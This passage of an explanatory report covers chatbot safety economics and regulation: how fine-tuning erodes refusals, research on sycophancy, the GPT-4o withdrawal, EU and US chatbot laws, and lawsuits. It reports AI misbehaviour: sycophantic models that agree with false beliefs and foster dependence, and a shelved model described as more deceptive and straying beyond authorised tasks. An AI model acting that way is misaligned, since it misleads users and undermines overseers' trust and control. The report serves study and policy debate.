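Aggregated analysis produces counts across many conversations without showing any conversation to the people who write the training examples. OpenAI's weekly estimates and its figures on countries and ages are examples. Such figures can show where training examples are missing, though not what a good reply would have been. If use is growing quickly in Tanzania, for instance, a developer could ask Tanzanian clinicians to write cases in Swahili. The three methods therefore work better together, with developers using the counts to choose subjects, clinicians writing the examples and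 simulated users supplying variations.

### Apps built on somebody else's model

Many people use a model through another company's app. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, though most of these probably don't run a public chatbot. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* argues that safety debates focus too much on the underlying models and too little on the products people use. It adds that responsibility is hard to assign when one company may supply the infrastructure, develop the model and run its own product.

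App makers often want to change a model's manner or teach it a subject, and they usually do this by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can weaken the original safeguards even if the new examples are harmless. Researchers have reported this effect since 2023, in open models and in one that customers could fine-tune through the developer's service. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on school mathematics was enough to cause it.

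Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 cheerful conversations about cooking. The data contains nothing unsafe, but every reply starts by answering the question because none of the questions calls for a refusal. Training therefore makes the model more likely to start answering any message, including a dangerous one. Early chat models were especially vulnerable because their refusals depended so much on the first few words of the reply.

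Companion apps run a different risk because their makers may fine-tune for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this can make a model agree with false beliefs without affecting its refusals.

An app maker's options depend on its access to the model. If it only sends messages to the developer's servers, it can't correct the model's training, but it can write a system prompt, run its own filters, pass on what it knows about a user's age and test the whole product before launch. If the developer allows it, the app maker can also stay with one version of the model until it has tested the next.

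An app maker that fine-tunes can mix safety examples into its own data. About one prompt in twenty that Olmo's developers used was a safety prompt. The same proportion would mean roughly 500 for the cooking company, although nobody has shown that it is right for a small dataset. The examples should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, or the app will start to refuse recipes that call for a blowtorch. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, or a shorter training run, also limits the loss of safety training. Running the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning will show how much of it is left. Commercial developers seldom publish their safety examples, so the app maker usually can't restore exactly what fine-tuning has weakened.

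An app maker that downloads an open-weight model can repeat any part of post-training, but it loses the filters on the original developer's service and has to supply its own. Its choice of model matters more in this case, because data filtering tends to survive harmless fine-tuning better than safeguards added later.

A company running a specialised app has the advantage of knowing more about its users than one running a general chatbot. If 3% of a companion app's users were at risk in a given week, and the model flagged 95% of them and 1% of the others, about three in four flagged users would be at risk, instead of one in eight. But a small company sees few cases. At ChatGPT's rate of 0.15%, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 people at risk each week, and the model would miss seven or eight of them. The company might never notice, and neither might the model's original developer,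 because OpenAI, for example, does not by default train on conversations that reach its models through other companies' apps.

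## Do commercial incentives and the law favour these safeguards?

A company that finds a fault in its chatbot has to decide whether repairing it is worth the money. Retraining takes staff and computing time, and a model that flatters people less may lose some users to a rival. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that flattery brings people back, so developers have little reason to train it away, and that users' approval then feeds into the next round of training. Anderson and colleagues add in *Position* that retention targets reward continued use even when a user would be better off using the chatbot less.

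A company with 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month would lose $120 million a year if a franker model drove away 1% of them (the figures are invented). Its accounts would not show the bad decisions and breakdowns that the model prevented. If every company made its model franker at once, users could not switch to a more flattering rival, but no company can arrange that alone. This is the usual economic argument for a law.

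### Do users reward flattery?

Cheng and colleagues tested the argument in two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves in it and read a chatbot's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Participants who got sycophantic replies rated them 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

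However, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No sensible safety training would produce a chatbot that condemns everyone, so the gap probably overstates what a company would lose by making its chatbot honest.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, a sycophantic one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

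The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. A product can apparently harm its users slightly and still get more business from them.

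Companies may have less incentive to make chatbots more flattering than they already are. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Human participants, who discussed policy or asked for feedback on emails, found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

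Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed small differences. If the pattern holds, a company gains little by making its chatbot more flattering but risks complaints by making it more accurate. All these experiments measured ratings and stated choices, so they don't show how many paying customers would leave.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

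The protest was about more than losing an agreeable chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many users were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, and some thought GPT-5 was less creative. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and found that almost 10% were mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI.

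OpenAI's response is better evidence of commercial pressure. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would finally retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that some subscribers had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Models that researchers fine-tuned for warmth agreed with more false beliefs, although warmth is not the same as sycophancy. OpenAI also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which leave part of the decision to the user.

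By January, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This understates the demand, because people on the free plan could not choose it. If the percentage was based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in October 2025, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were preparing their own replacements. OpenAI was keeping the model available to software developers for the time being, so retiring it from ChatGPT did not remove it from the market.

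### What flattery can cost a company

Flattery puts some users off. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments. People described testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, comparing its answers with those of rivals, and losing trust when it praised everything or reversed itself. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation. The team searched for words related to flattery, so its sample favours people who notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one, and customers who don't notice flattery can't switch to a rival because of it.

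Business customers have a stronger reason than consumers to object to a model that agrees with their mistakes, since an error in a contract or a program can cost them money. When the same model serves both markets, consumers benefit from what businesses demand, but a business is unlikely to test how the model treats a lonely teenager. A company that charges consumers a flat subscription wants them to renew, but not necessarily to chat for hours, because each extra message adds to its computing costs. Advertising gives a company more reason to prolong conversations.

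A company may also hold a model back. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a launch in a very competitive market, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But those faults would also alarm businesses that let the model act on their behalf, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model for flattery that users enjoy. In April 2025 it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

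### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates training more closely than the American laws discussed here. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

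The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation mainly as influence over large populations or important decision-makers, which is a poor fit for a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include serious effects on public health, so the Commission could argue that widespread dependence counts as a systemic risk.

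The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers, which include demanding information, examining a model, requiring changes and having it withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and it may lack the staff to go much further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

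Other parts of the Act apply to the finished product. Article 5 bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Article 50 requires that chatbot users be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The EU also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

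California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines such a chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so general-purpose products may qualify. The operator must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many crisis referrals it has made.

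The law has no rule about training, and an operator could comply with much of it by using notices and filters. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In the invented example, a franker model would cost the company $120 million a year, as much as 120,000 violations at the $1,000 minimum.

An earlier version of the bill went further, with regular audits by an independent third party and a public summary of the results, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another analysis, for the California Legislature, mentions a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement, meaning rewards offered to users, not the scores used in reinforcement learning. Lawmakers later replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

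Newer state laws deal more directly with how chatbots talk to users. FPF's *The Rest of the West* compares California's law with those of Oregon and Washington, both due to take effect in January 2027. Washington will restrict excessive praise of minors, imitation of romantic relationships with them, and replies that discourage them from taking breaks or promote isolation. Oregon will forbid replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence. A blocklist can't easily detect excessive praise, so operators will probably need to change the model's training or at least its instructions.

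California passed a second law in September 2026. It sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans, built-in mental health resources, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the law. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York has required self-harm protocols and regular notices since November 2025. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had passed such laws by mid-2026.

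The United States also has general consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The commission had not found that any of them had broken the law. It can sometimes make a company delete a trained model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete algorithms developed with photos the company had obtained by misleading users. That remedy would be harder to apply to a chatbot with a harmful manner if its training data was lawful.

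State attorneys general have addressed that problem more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" replies and asked for safety tests before release and outside audits. The letter warned the companies but created no new legal duty.

| Law | Does it govern training? | What else does it govern? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, through documentation and risk reduction, but with no fixed method | Incident reports |
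| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Only indirectly | Harmful manipulation, notices |
| California, SB 243 | No | Crisis protocol, notices, sexual content for known minors |
| California, 2026 law | Perhaps indirectly, through safety plans | Time limits, alerts to parents |
| Washington, from 2027 | Indirectly, through limits on praise and emotional appeals | Notices, self-harm protocol |
| US consumer-protection law | Only where training involved deception or unfairness | Misleading claims, unfair design |

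### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits can challenge training decisions that no statute mentions. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and draw children into dependence, and had trained its model on data known to contain toxic and sexual material. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others before any court had ruled on whether the training or the design caused her son's death.

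The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company built GPT-4o to encourage dependence through memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement, and cut safety testing short to launch before a Google product. They later alleged that OpenAI had also weakened the model's rules on self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits filed that month, four of them over suicides, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

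If the cases go to trial, they could reveal how OpenAI chose its reward signals and the results of its tests, which no notice requirement would do. A family would still have to show that a particular training choice contributed to a particular death, and researchers struggle to separate such causes even in controlled experiments.

Large damages deter a company only while it can pay them. Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the bankruptcy alone doesn't prove that they did. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue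 and adults' data will pass to the buyer, but minors' accounts and data will not. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to selling users' chats.

### Letting outsiders check the training

Publishing the training safeguards would be the cheapest reform. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode of a chatbot is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and how often each new release agrees or disagrees with users in the same test conversations. An exact list of filtered terms or trained refusals could help attackers and competitors, but a company could disclose whether user ratings enter the reward, and which tests can block a launch, without revealing training examples. Vague disclosures are the greater danger, since almost any company could claim to optimise for "helpfulness".

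An outside auditor could check such claims against confidential records. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call for audits of sycophancy and other psychological risks before release, and monitoring afterwards. Small companies would find audits hardest to afford, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one. It would make sense to reserve full audits for the largest services and repeat a smaller set of tests at each release.

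Researchers could ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor thought of. Dohnány and colleagues propose that companies share safety data with researchers and regulators as conversation analyses that protect users' privacy. These analyses could show that a problem is becoming more common, but usually not how it began. Sharing full conversations would raise the same privacy problems as training on them. Access to earlier versions of a model would raise fewer privacy problems and would let researchers test whether an update had made the model worse.

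Dohnány and colleagues also propose a public reporting system like the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. They don't have to prove that the medicine was responsible, and the regulator investigates if many similar reports arrive. For chatbots, a teacher or therapist could report a pupil's or patient's growing delusion even if the company's detectors had missed it. Each report would need the date and, if possible, the model version and memory settings, because a chatbot, unlike a medicine, can change overnight. The number of reports would not measure how common a harm is, because news coverage would prompt more reports and many isolated users would never file one.

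Existing reporting rules leave a gap that such a scheme could fill. The EU's rules for advanced models rely on the developer to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate 2025 law, also lets members of the public report them. But it covers dangers such as stolen models and loss of control, not a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

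Free-speech objections apply much more strongly to some of these measures than to others. FPF expects the state laws may face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. To enforce Washington's limit on excessive praise, a court would have to decide how much praise is too much, and a government with that power could also try to control which opinions a chatbot supports. Duties to test a model, report deaths or admit auditors are probably easier to defend in court because they leave the wording of replies to the company. Companies can still object to being forced to publish statements about their products.
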